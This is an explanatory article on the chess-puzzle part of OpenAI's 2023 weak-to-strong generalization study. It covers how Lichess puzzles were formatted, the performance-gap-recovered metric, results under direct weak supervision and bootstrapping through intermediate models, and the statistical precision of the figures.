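# Chess puzzle results in OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization study

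## What the chess experiment asked and how it was built

Weak-to-strong generalization in machine learning occurs when a large model learns a task from the answers of a smaller, less accurate model and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the term in a December 2023 paper that looked for the effect in three kinds of task, including chess puzzles. In the chess experiment, a small language model learned to pick the best move in a puzzle, and a larger model then learned from the small model's picks, including the wrong ones. The researchers measured how much of the larger model's chess ability this training brought out, and found that it depended a good deal on the difference in size between the two models.

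The experiment was motivated by a problem in supervising language models. Developers steer these models largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this works when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. As a case where raters cannot, they give an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably check whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says humans would be "weak supervisors" of such systems.

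In 2023 the team had no superhuman system to experiment on, so it used a small model in place of the human and a much larger model in place of the superhuman system. Because the researchers have the correct answers, they can check how well the larger model does after training on flawed ones. The work came out of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up earlier that year to study the control of superhuman AI, and a conference version followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, worked on that project too.

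### Why a student might outdo its supervisor

The larger model might not do any better than the smaller one, because it is trained to reproduce the smaller model's answers, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would become a copy of the smaller model.

The opposing argument is based on what large language models have already learned. They are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, then finetuned on a much smaller set of examples of one task. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model has often picked up the relevant skill in pretraining, so finetuning only has to bring it out. A model pretrained on a great many chess games may already be able to find a queen sacrifice that the small model misses. The small model's answers would then serve mainly to show that the task is to produce strong moves,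 and the larger model could learn this without copying the errors.

Whether the student copies its supervisor's errors or improves on them depends partly on what the errors are like. In a side experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of flawed labels with the same accuracy. They made one set with a restricted version of the student, which the student could imitate perfectly, and the other by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The student improved little on the first set but did much better than the second, because random errors have no pattern it could learn. A weak chess model's mistakes presumably fall somewhere between the two. A habit of taking pieces that turn out to be defended would be easy to copy, but miscalculations in complicated positions might have no pattern the student could learn.

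Copying the supervisor may be easier to avoid in the experiment than it will be in future systems. Those systems will have trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, including their mistakes. The larger models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting smaller language models. Burns and colleagues list this mismatch among the main differences between their setup and the problem they care about.

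### Three models and one ratio

For each task, the researchers train three models. The first is the weak supervisor, a small pretrained model finetuned on ground-truth labels (the correct answers in the dataset). It then answers examples it did not train on, and these answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. If the supervisor labeled its own training examples, it could repeat correct answers it had memorized, and the labels would overstate its ability.

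The researchers next finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. The simplest version, direct weak supervision, consists of this one step alone. Burns and colleagues call it naive finetuning. Finally, the researchers finetune a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on ground-truth labels. This copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, the level the student might have reached with a perfect supervisor.

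To compare results across models and tasks, the paper puts the three accuracies into one ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor solves 30% of the test puzzles, the larger model solves 70% after training on correct solutions, and the student solves 46% after training on the supervisor's moves. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 40 percentage points, and the student recovers 16 of them, so PGR is 16/40, or 0.4. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. It can also be negative. A student that solved 26% of the puzzles would have a PGR of −0.1.

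PGR depends on the student's ceiling as well as its accuracy after weak supervision. If an even larger model has a ceiling of 80% and also solves 46% of the puzzles after training on the same weak labels, its PGR is 16/50, or 0.32. This is lower than the previous student's PGR, although the two play equally well. The weak labels failed to bring out the larger model's extra ability, which is a shortcoming, but a different one from playing worse. Telling the two apart requires the accuracies. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling are close together, because the denominator is then small.

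Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows". This is a reasonable intuition, but the ceiling measures only the accuracy one model reaches after finetuning on a particular amount of correct data. The model may have acquired some of the skill behind that accuracy during finetuning rather than in pretraining. If so, a weak supervisor could hardly have been expected to elicit that skill, which accounts for part of the gap.

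This kind of ceiling would also not exist in the situation the experiment imitates, because nobody there has the correct answers. The researchers used ground-truth labels for measurement, and they acknowledge that they checked students against those labels many times while developing their methods. This creates some risk of favoring methods that happen to suit the test. To reduce this risk, they kept the largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language datasets out of development.

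### Tasks and models

The study applied this design to three families of task:

- The language tasks are 22 public classification datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which the researchers converted into questions with two possible answers.
- In the chess task, the model reads the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and has to produce the best next move.
- In the reward modeling task, the model predicts which of two replies in a conversation a human rater preferred, using OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models, the components that score outputs in RLHF.

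Chess is the only generative task among the study's three kinds of task. The model writes its move as text, and nothing limits it to legal moves. In the other two, it chooses between two options.

All the models belong to one series and share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining dataset. They differ in pretraining compute, which increases by a factor of ten million from the smallest model to the largest. The supervisor-student gap is the difference in pretraining compute between the two models in a pair. The series does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so when Burns and colleagues refer to a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, they mean a small model from this series.

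Every model in the series is a base model, meaning it has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. This is convenient for chess because a base model given the opening moves of a game will continue the text, and a plausible continuation is the next move.

### From a Lichess puzzle to a line of text

The puzzles come from Lichess, a free, open-source chess server that generates them automatically from its users' games. A chess engine, a program that calculates moves far more accurately than any human, searches the games for positions in which one side has a single clearly best move, usually followed by more such moves. In 2021 the puzzles were drawn from 200 million games using the engine Stockfish, according to Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. The collection has since grown.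 Lichess now reports that it has analysed 600 million games, using more than 100 years of processor time, and its July 2026 file contains about six million puzzles.

Lichess describes the solver's moves as "only moves", meaning that any other move would make the solver's position considerably worse. The one stated exception is checkmate in one move, where several moves may give checkmate and the website accepts any of them. This property is helpful for an experiment with one correct answer per example, because in most chess positions several moves are about equally good, and marking all but one of them wrong would make little sense.

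Burns and colleagues cite Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) as the origin of their dataset of Lichess puzzles. That earlier paper, *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, studied whether neural networks trained on easy problems can solve harder ones if they run for more steps. Its networks received the board as twelve 8×8 grids, one for each type and color of piece, and marked the squares where the right move begins and ends. They trained on 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385 and were tested on 100,000 rated above it. For their main experiment, Burns and colleagues instead drew training puzzles at random from the whole range of difficulty. They also replaced the grids with text, which language models need as input, and wrote each puzzle in the format the models had already seen in their pretraining data.

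That format is Portable Game Notation (PGN), the standard way of recording a game as a list of moves. The prompt for a puzzle contains every move from the start of the game to the puzzle position and ends where the next move should come. The puzzle file does not list those earlier moves, but it links to the source game, which is presumably how the researchers recovered them. The prompt has no diagram or list of pieces, so the model has to work out the position from the moves alone. *Trust Functions* (2026), a later weak-to-strong study that also uses chess puzzles, instead lists each piece with its square.

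The paper includes two sample puzzles in chess notation, one easy and one hard. A capital letter stands for a piece (Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, K for king), and a move without a capital is usually a pawn move. A letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8 give the square where the piece lands. An "x" marks a capture, and a "+" marks a check, an attack on the enemy king. In the prompts, every move is numbered and Black's moves have three dots after the number, as in "1. d4 1... Nf6".

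In the easy puzzle, rated 695, the prompt runs through White's 22nd move and stops at "22...", which leaves Black to play. White has just moved a rook to c1, where it attacks Black's queen. The label is "Qxc1+", meaning the queen takes the rook and gives check. White can recapture with the bishop on e3, but that opens the e-file for Black's rook, which moves to e1 and delivers checkmate. If White instead blocks the check with the queen, Black captures it, which is also checkmate.

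The hard puzzle, rated 2253, comes from a longer game. The prompt ends after Black's 41st move, and the label is White's reply, "Qf5". This queen move neither captures anything nor gives check, so it lacks the two cues that make many tactical moves easy for a human solver to notice. The prompt is also nearly twice as long as the easy puzzle's, so a model has to track many more changes on the board.

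Both prompts end with a move by the opponent because Lichess stores each puzzle as the position before that move, then the move itself, then the solution. A solver on the website has to find the entire solution, but the models had to find only its first move. In the easy example, a model that writes "Qxc1+" gets full credit even if it couldn't find the checkmate that follows. It might have written the move only because it captures a rook.

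### What a puzzle rating measures

The numbers 695 and 2253 are puzzle Elo ratings, named after the rating system used for chess players. A player's rating rises with a win and falls with a loss, by an amount that depends on the opponent's strength. Lichess rates puzzles in the same way, counting each attempt as a rated game between a person and a puzzle, as the site explains in *new puzzles are here*. If the person solves the puzzle, their rating rises and the puzzle's falls. If they fail, the opposite happens. After enough attempts, the puzzle's rating settles roughly at the level of players who solve it about half the time.

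Lichess rates puzzles with Glicko-2, a later system than Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Burns and colleagues refer to the standard Elo algorithm and call the ratings "puzzle Elo", but the difference does not affect the chess results.

*Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) reports a mean rating of 1516 and a standard deviation of 543 for its 4.2 million Lichess puzzles. The easy example is therefore about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and the hard one slightly less than that above it, so neither is extreme. Most of the ratings are fairly precise, with a typical uncertainty of 80 to 90 points, but the uncertainty often exceeds 200 points for puzzles that few people have tried.

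Burns and colleagues mention two weaknesses in using the rating to measure how hard a puzzle is for a model. First, the rating reflects the difficulty of the complete solution, but the model only has to produce the first move. A puzzle with an easy first move and a very hard third one therefore gets a high rating. Second, the rating reflects difficulty for people. A position that a person understands at a glance may be hard for a model that has to reconstruct it from forty moves of text.

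### Training and scoring

The researchers trained the weak supervisors on the correct first moves of 50,000 randomly drawn puzzles. Each supervisor then labeled another 50,000 puzzles, and the student trained on those labels. A further 5,000 puzzles served as the test. The student's training data therefore included the correct move for a puzzle only when its supervisor had predicted it.

Each finetuning run went through its 50,000 puzzles five times (five epochs) in batches of 32, which comes to roughly 7,800 updates of the model. Burns and colleagues did not use early stopping, which ends a run once performance on a separate set of examples stops improving, although they did use it in the language tasks. Each chess student therefore trained on every weak label five times, which gave it ample opportunity to learn its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers saw students overfit in this way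 in the other two task families, where accuracy on the true answers often rose at first and then fell when the supervisor-student gap was large. They do not show the corresponding curves for chess, so some chess students may have been better halfway through training than at the end.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The researchers set it to 0 for both the weak labels and the test answers, so the model always chose the most probable continuation. Each weak label is therefore a single move, with no indication of how confident the supervisor was. If a supervisor gives 35% probability to a wrong move and 34% to the right one, its label is the wrong move, and the student can't distinguish it from the label of a supervisor that gave the right move almost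 no probability. In the language tasks, the labels were the supervisor's probabilities, so they showed the student how confident the supervisor was.

A test puzzle counts as solved only if the model's move exactly matches the listed one. Any other move counts as wrong, whether it is illegal, a sensible second-best, or a good alternative that the puzzle file does not list. Random guessing would rarely succeed, because a middlegame position typically allows thirty or more legal moves.

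With 5,000 test puzzles, the accuracies are reasonably precise. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error from sampling puzzles is about 1.4 percentage points either way. The effect on PGR depends on its denominator, the gap between supervisor and ceiling. An error of 1.4 points in the student's accuracy shifts PGR by less than 0.04 if that gap is 40 points, but by 0.28 if it is 5 points. PGR values are therefore less reliable for neighboring model sizes than for distant ones.

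OpenAI's published code is of limited help in rerunning the experiment. According to the README of *Weak-to-strong generalization*, the main part of the code is a re-implementation for binary classification tasks, and the settings differ from those in the paper.

### The chess games in pretraining

The models already had some exposure to chess. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues disclose that the GPT-4 pretraining dataset included chess games in PGN format, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher, about the level of a strong club player. This figure is not comparable with a puzzle rating of 1800, since game and puzzle ratings come from separate pools. In a November 2024 post, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) observed that only OpenAI's models had so far shown any talent for chess, and suggested that this selection of games might explain why. His explanation is a plausible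 guess, but it concerns the models of 2024 rather than those in the 2023 study.

Those games show the moves people played, while solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. The two very often coincide, but puzzles come from positions where a lot depends on one move, and people also go wrong in such positions. In the easy example, Black could have missed the queen sacrifice and moved the attacked queen to safety. The record would then show the retreat, and a model that had learned to predict such records well would give the retreat a fair share of its probability. Always choosing the most probable move removes isolated blunders, because most players at that level don't make them, but it still reproduces the mistakes that are common to most of those players.

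Finetuning on puzzles therefore trains the model to predict the best move instead of the move a good player would probably make. Correct solutions show the best move in every example, while weak labels show it only when the supervisor found it. Because the supervisor was pretrained on the same kind of games as the student, some of its errors may well be ordinary human errors to which the student already assigns a fairly high probability.

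The chess games in the pretraining data also affect how far the results carry over to superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues call the problem pretraining leakage. Their models were pretrained on a great deal of skilled human work, so skills learned from it may be unusually easy to elicit through finetuning. A superhuman skill could not be learned by imitating people, so it might be harder to elicit. Chess falls between these cases because the pretraining games contain many good moves but do not mark the best ones, so solving a puzzle takes some skill beyond imitation. How much is hard to say, partly because the puzzles come from games on a public server, and the paper's account of its chess data does not mention checking whether any of those games were also in the pretraining set.

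## Accuracy and gap recovered when small models supervise large ones directly

Burns and colleagues found that, under direct weak supervision, chess students recovered a fair share of the performance gap when they were only somewhat larger than their supervisors. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 40% for some of these pairs, but close to zero when the supervisors were the smallest models in the series. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

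The researchers plotted these results in two graphs. One plots accuracy, the percentage of test puzzles solved, against the student's pretraining compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. A black curve shows the ceiling up to GPT-4. Each colored curve shows the students of a single supervisor, and the supervisors' compute ranges from about a ten-millionth to about a tenth of GPT-4's. The other graph plots PGR instead of accuracy.

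In a December 2023 talk, Burns and colleagues explained how to read such curves. The colored curve would lie on the ceiling curve if the weak labels brought out everything the students could do, and it would be flat if the students never outperformed their supervisor.

With the smallest supervisors, the chess curves look flat, and GPT-4 solved roughly as many puzzles as far smaller students trained on the same labels. The students may still have improved slightly on their supervisors. In an invented example, a supervisor solves 5% of the puzzles, the ceiling is 85%, and performance gap recovered (PGR) is 3%. The student then solves 7.4%, about half as many again as its supervisor, but the curve would look almost level on an axis from 0 to 100. Burns and colleagues describe PGR as "almost universally positive" across their three kinds of task, which is compatible with gains this small.

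Poor labels are a likely reason for the flat curves. A supervisor that solves 5% of the puzzles gets 47,500 of its 50,000 labels wrong, so the student sees little evidence that the task is to find the best move. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern in chess and on the language tasks, but the accuracies they quote probably come from the language tasks, where there are two possible answers and 60% is barely better than guessing. In chess, 60% accuracy would mean finding the one right move in most puzzles.

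### Larger supervisors

PGR increased substantially with the size of the supervisor. Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because the ceiling for a given student is fixed. A more accurate supervisor leaves a smaller gap, so the same improvement recovers a larger share of it. If the ceiling is 60% and the student beats its supervisor by 5 percentage points, PGR is 12.5% when the supervisor scores 20% and 33% when it scores 45%.

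Larger supervisors did nevertheless produce better students. Rearranging the definition of PGR gives the student's accuracy as a weighted average of the other two:

student accuracy = (1 − PGR) × supervisor accuracy + PGR × strong ceiling

If the supervisor's accuracy and PGR both rise while the ceiling stays fixed, this average must rise too. In the example above, the student's accuracy rises from 25% to 50%. A given student was therefore more accurate after training on a larger supervisor's labels, provided that the larger supervisor was more accurate than the smaller one.

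The 40% figure applies to pairs of similar size, whose gap in accuracy may be modest. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 percentage points apart, a PGR of 40% means that the student's accuracy is 4 points higher than its supervisor's. Burns and colleagues write that PGR "can be above 40%" for small gaps, which describes the better results, not the typical one. They don't give an average for chess.

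Burns and colleagues also don't say what counts as a small gap, but a talk they gave to the OpenAI Forum in February 2024 contains a hint. Co-author Pavel Izmailov said that results looked good when the difference in capacity was not very large, as when GPT-3 supervises GPT-3.5. He was probably talking about chess, since he made the remark between discussing the language tasks and reward modeling.

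### GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor

The bar chart near the start of Burns and colleagues' paper shows one chess pair, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Its four chess bars give the accuracy of the supervisor, of GPT-4 trained directly on the supervisor's labels, of GPT-4 trained by bootstrapping (the method that worked best in chess, which passes the labels through models of intermediate size), and of GPT-4 trained on ground-truth labels. When trained directly on the supervisor's labels, GPT-4 was more accurate than the supervisor but less accurate than when trained on ground-truth labels.

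Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 conference version gives these chess accuracies as numbers. In the February 2024 talk, Izmailov gave accuracies of about 62% for a GPT-2-level supervisor and 90% for GPT-4 when each is trained on ground-truth labels. These figures are almost certainly for the language tasks rather than chess, because Burns had earlier given a supervisor accuracy of a little over 60% for a language task with the same pair of models.

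The bar heights are also hard to compare across tasks because the panels have different scales. In Burns and colleagues' conference version, the vertical axis runs from 0 to 100% for chess, from 50 to 100% for the language task and from 50 to 75% for reward modeling. A difference of 10 percentage points takes up a tenth of the chess panel, a fifth of the language panel and two fifths of the reward modeling panel, so a reader who compares the bars by eye will underestimate the differences in chess.

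A single pair also can't show how the result depends on the student's size. The GPT-4 bar corresponds to the right-hand end of one colored curve in the accuracy graph. A student with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute might have solved as many puzzles, or more, after training on the same labels.

### Two ways for PGR to fall

With the same supervisor, a larger student can have a lower PGR either because its ceiling is higher or because it solves fewer puzzles. The following numbers are invented to illustrate these two cases.

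| Student | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 26% | 35% | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Large, if accuracy stalls | 20% | 27% | 65% | 16% |
| Large, if accuracy drops | 20% | 24% | 65% | 9% |

If the large student's accuracy levels off at 27%, no student in the table plays worse than a smaller one. PGR still falls from 40% to 16%, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling grows from 15 percentage points to 45. If the large student's accuracy instead drops to 24%, PGR falls to 9%. About half of the fall from 23% to 9% then comes from the higher ceiling, and the rest from the student's weaker play.

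If accuracy stalls as the student gets larger, the larger student wastes compute but is no less accurate. If accuracy drops, the smaller student is the better choice, but someone without ground-truth labels might be unable to tell.

The published chess results mostly fit a stall in student accuracy as students get larger. Burns and colleagues write that under direct weak supervision the accuracy curves flatten as the supervisor-student gap grows, and Izmailov said in the February 2024 talk that they "flatten out eventually". If students stay at the same level above their supervisor while PGR falls, the ceiling must be rising. That is plausible, because larger models solve more puzzles even without finetuning. With the smallest supervisors, PGR is so low throughout that it has little room to fall. The stall therefore matters most for the larger supervisors, whose students improve with size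 at first and then stop.

The evidence that accuracy drops is weaker. In the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues say that the accuracy curves "appear concave, potentially exhibiting inverse scaling". Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse at a task. A concave curve on this graph is one where each tenfold increase in the student's compute adds less accuracy than the one before. Such a curve can still rise all the way, as it would with accuracies of 20%, 26%, 29% and 30%. If it does turn down, it keeps falling, so any inverse scaling would be found among the largest students.

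The paper's text doesn't identify the supervisors or student sizes for which accuracy might be dropping. The conference version keeps the finding that PGR falls with student size but omits the sentence about inverse scaling without explanation, possibly to save space, since it also moves much other material to its appendix. The claim is qualified with "potentially" and is probably best read as tentative.

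If accuracy does drop, the students may have overfitted during their five passes through the weak labels. The reward modeling students made only one pass, and the language students at most two. To estimate how much overfitting hurt those students, Burns and colleagues used ground-truth labels to pick the best point to stop training, which a real supervisor could not do. Stopping there rather than at the end of training raised PGR by around 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. They give no such estimate for chess. If the large chess students overfitted in the same way, the training schedule partly explains the flattening, and stopping earlier would have given higher accuracies at the right-hand end of the curves.

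### How precise the chess figures are

The standard error of an accuracy, which measures how much it typically varies from one sample of test puzzles to another, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of puzzles. With 5,000 puzzles it is largest at an accuracy of 50%, where it comes to 0.7 percentage points. At 20% it is just under 0.6 points, and at 5% it is 0.3.

For PGR, write w for the supervisor's accuracy, s for the student's and c for the ceiling. If the sampling errors in the three accuracies are independent, the standard error (SE) of PGR is approximately

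SE(PGR) = √(SE(s)² + (1 − PGR)² × SE(w)² + PGR² × SE(c)²) / (c − w)

For the small student in the table, with a gap of 15 points, this gives a standard error of 5 percentage points on a PGR of 40%. For the large student whose accuracy stalls, the gap is 45 points and the standard error is just under 2 points. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 22% and the ceiling is 25%, the gap is only 5 points. PGR is again 40%, but its standard error is 14 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 68%. The highest PGR values in chess come from pairs with small gaps, where the ratio is least reliable.

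These error estimates are probably somewhat too large, because the models presumably all took the same test. A sample with many easy puzzles raises all three accuracies. If it raises them equally, PGR doesn't change, because both differences in the formula stay the same. Even without this correction, sampling error could hardly explain the table's fall in PGR from 40% to 16%.

A drop in the student's own accuracy is harder to establish. For two students that each solve about 27% of the puzzles, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 percentage points, again assuming independent errors. The larger student would have to score about 1.7 points lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That gap is less than a fiftieth of the height of the axis on the accuracy graph, so a reader could easily miss a real decline of a point or two, or mistake a chance dip for the start of one.

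Sampling the test puzzles is only one source of variation. Finetuning the same model again, with the examples in a different order or with another 50,000 puzzles, would produce a somewhat different student. Burns and colleagues mention no repeated chess runs that would measure this variation, and no error bars on the chess curves. They do describe error bars for an analysis of overfitting on the language tasks, where they could average over many datasets and pairs of models, but chess has only one dataset.

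An audience member at the February 2024 talk asked whether PGR could exceed 100%. Izmailov answered that it sometimes does in practice, but usually because of random noise. Noise can easily have this effect when the gap is small. With a gap of 2 points and accuracies near 20%, the standard error of PGR would be around 36 points.

An unusual run can also affect many points on the graphs. All the students on one colored curve share a supervisor, so a supervisor that turned out unusually well or badly would shift the whole curve. All the students of one size share a ceiling, so an unusually low ceiling would raise PGR for every one of them. The points are not all independent, so there is less evidence than their number makes it seem. Still, Burns and colleagues report the fall in PGR as a general pattern across supervisors, over student sizes spanning many orders of magnitude, and a few unusual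 runs are unlikely to have produced all of it.

The GPT-4 results, at the right-hand end of each curve, are a fairer test than the rest because the researchers held GPT-4 out while developing their methods. This matters less for direct weak supervision, which has few parts to adjust. The researchers did not hold out the chess task itself, because they had no second chess dataset to set aside.

Holding GPT-4 out of tuning might have made its chess results slightly worse. On the language tasks, the researchers tuned their training settings only on smaller models. If they did the same in chess, five passes through the data may not have been the best choice for GPT-4. The ceiling models also trained for five passes, so a poor setting could have lowered both their accuracy and the student's. But extra passes probably do less harm when the labels are correct than when they include a weak supervisor's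 mistakes.

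## Passing supervision through models of intermediate size

Burns and colleagues got better chess results when they replaced one large supervisor-student gap with several smaller ones. In this method, called bootstrapping, a small model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Bootstrapping raised performance gap recovered (PGR), most of all for the larger students. However, GPT-4 at the end of a chain still solved fewer puzzles than it did after training on correct moves.

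The idea comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Burns and colleagues trace it to posts from 2018 and 2019 by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In this approach, people first align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, then use that system to align a more capable one, and repeat. No supervisor has to judge a system far beyond its own level. In the chess version, the smallest model replaces the people, and each model passes only a list of moves to the next.

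In research on noisy labels, "bootstrapping" refers to a different technique, in which a model trains on a blend of the given label and its own prediction. In the chess method, each student trains only on the moves chosen by the model before it.

### The procedure

Each chain has four models: the original supervisor, two models of intermediate size and the final student. It runs as follows:

1. The supervisor trains on the correct first moves of 50,000 puzzles.
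2. The supervisor picks a move for each of 50,000 new puzzles, and the smaller intermediate model trains on those moves.
3. The smaller intermediate model labels another 50,000 new puzzles for the larger intermediate model.
4. The larger intermediate model labels a further 50,000 new puzzles for the final student.

Only the first model in the chain trains on correct answers. Every later model trains on weak labels, making five passes through the data, as in direct weak supervision.

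Using new puzzles at each step matters because a model that has gone through 50,000 puzzles five times has probably memorized some of its supervisor's moves, including mistakes. If it labeled the same puzzles again, it would pass many of those mistakes on to the next model. On new puzzles, it has to choose a move based on what it has learned.

Burns and colleagues don't list the sizes of the intermediate models in the text. If the final student had a million times the supervisor's pretraining compute and the sizes were evenly spaced, each model would have a hundred times the compute of the one before, a step that is small only compared with the whole gap.

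### What bootstrapping changed in chess

Burns and colleagues plotted the bootstrapped models on the same graph as the students trained by direct weak supervision. The directly supervised students' accuracy levels off as the supervisor-student gap grows, whereas the bootstrapped models' accuracy keeps rising with size. Burns and colleagues call the improvement substantial but give no chess accuracies or PGR values for it in the text, so readers can only estimate its size from the graph. In the accompanying announcement, they were more restrained and listed bootstrapping among several "signs of life".

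The larger students gained the most partly because of how the chain is built. The plotted points include the intermediate models, and the smallest of these trained directly on the original supervisor's labels, as it would have without bootstrapping. Any benefit from bootstrapping can therefore appear only in the larger models later in the chain.

The rising accuracy is also less surprising than it looks, because a model in the chain outperforms the one before it whenever the PGR of that step is positive. If all three steps have a positive PGR, accuracy rises along the whole chain. For direct students, a positive PGR only means that each one beats the original supervisor, so their accuracy can stall as they get larger.

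The more informative comparison is between two copies of the same large model, one trained directly by the original supervisor and the other trained at the end of a chain of intermediate models that began with that supervisor. The copy at the end of the chain solved more puzzles. Its teacher had not been trained on correct labels either, but that teacher's moves were evidently more useful to learn from than the original supervisor's.

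### Why several small steps can beat a large one

In the direct results, PGR was fairly high when student and supervisor were close in size and low when they were far apart. This gave Burns and colleagues reason to think that a series of small steps might recover more than one big step. An example with invented numbers illustrates the possible gain. The supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the three larger models have ceilings of 35%, 50% and 65%. Each model recovers the same share of the gap between its teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling.

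| Model | Strong ceiling | Accuracy at 40% per step | Accuracy at 20% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | – | 20% | 20% |
| Smaller intermediate model | 35% | 26% | 23% |
| Larger intermediate model | 50% | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Final student | 65% | 47.4% | 35.7% |
| **PGR over the whole chain** | | **61%** | **35%** |

In the 40% column, the smaller intermediate model gains 6 points, which is 40% of the 15 points between 20% and its ceiling of 35%. The larger one starts from 26% and gains 40% of the 24 points up to its ceiling of 50%. The final student starts from 35.6% and gains 40% of the 29.4 points up to its ceiling of 65%. It ends 27.4 points above the original supervisor, out of a possible 45, so PGR over the whole chain is 61%.

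If r is the share recovered at each step and the ceilings rise evenly from the supervisor's accuracy, as they do here, the result after three steps is

PGR over the chain = r + (2/3) × r(1 − r) + (1/3) × r(1 − r)²

The first term, r, is what the final student would recover if its teacher were no better than the original supervisor. The other two are the contributions of the larger and the smaller intermediate model, which shrink as they pass up the chain. At 40% per step, the terms are 40, 16 and about 5 percentage points.

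A chain therefore has two possible advantages over a single step. Each small step may recover a larger share of its gap, as happened in chess. The gains also accumulate, so a chain recovers more than r even if r is no higher for small steps than for large ones. If a direct student reaches only 27% when its ceiling is 65%, its PGR is 16%, and the chain does better even in the 20% column.

The example assumes that r stays the same along the chain, which may be too optimistic. The direct chess results come from supervisors trained on correct moves. An intermediate model in a chain is trained on a weaker model's moves, so it may make different kinds of mistakes, even if it makes the same number. The high PGR for small gaps under direct supervision is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that later steps of a chain will do as well.

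### Smaller gains on the other tasks

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements from bootstrapping on the language tasks and none in reward modeling. Earlier in the project, they had seen positive results with linear probing, which takes less compute than finetuning and fits a simple classifier to the model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. The benefit mostly did not carry over to finetuning outside chess.

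Burns and colleagues' explanation is that large gaps between supervisor and student were not a special problem on the language tasks or in reward modeling, so there was less to gain from breaking them up. PGR rose or stayed roughly constant on those tasks as the gap grew, whereas in chess it fell. They say in the 2023 paper that this "makes sense intuitively", but call it a conjecture in the 2024 conference version.

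The arithmetic supports this explanation for the language tasks, where PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. If a direct student recovers 50% of the gap in the example above, it reaches 42.5%. A chain whose small steps recover only 30% each ends at 42.0%, slightly worse than the direct student, while a chain whose steps recover 40% each ends at 47.4%, about 5 points better. A chain can therefore help a little or not at all, depending on how much less the small steps recover.

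Reward modeling fits less well, because PGR there was usually about 10% regardless of the gap. If every step in a chain recovered 10%, the formula would give a PGR of about 19% over three steps, almost double the direct result. A constant PGR should therefore leave some room for bootstrapping to help, but Burns and colleagues saw no improvement.

The improvement may have been too small to notice. Accuracies on the paper's reward modeling graph span only about 12 percentage points, so a rise in PGR from 10% to 19% would add about one point of accuracy. The experiments were also preliminary. Another possibility is that the later steps recovered less than the first, in which case the arithmetic overstates what a chain can do, perhaps in chess as well.

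Burns and colleagues concluded in 2023 that bootstrapping was a plausible method to pursue, but that its simple form would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. The conference version drops this warning and calls the method "promising" instead of "plausible", although it reports no stronger results. The earlier wording seems more accurate, since the method clearly helped on only one of three kinds of task.

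### Smaller steps or more puzzles?

Direct weak supervision trained one student on 50,000 weak labels, while bootstrapping trained three models in turn, using a total of 150,000 weak labels on three separate sets of puzzles. Some of the benefit of bootstrapping might therefore come from the additional puzzles or rounds of training rather than from the smaller steps between models.

One way to control for the number of puzzles is to train a direct student on 150,000 of the original supervisor's labels. Another is to run a chain on 50,000 puzzles in total, about 16,700 at each step. Burns and colleagues mention neither control in their account of the chess experiments, so the published comparison can't fully separate the effect of step size from that of the amount of data.

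The design rules out the simplest version of the objection, because the final student trained on 50,000 puzzles for the same number of passes in both methods. Each intermediate model also had no more training than a direct student of its size. The additional puzzles could help the final student only indirectly, by letting the intermediate models learn from one set and label another. The final student benefits if those labels are better than the original supervisor's.

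It is less clear how well a student trained directly by the weak supervisor would do with three times as many labels. The extra labels could make it worse, because a student that fit unlimited data perfectly would become a copy of its supervisor.

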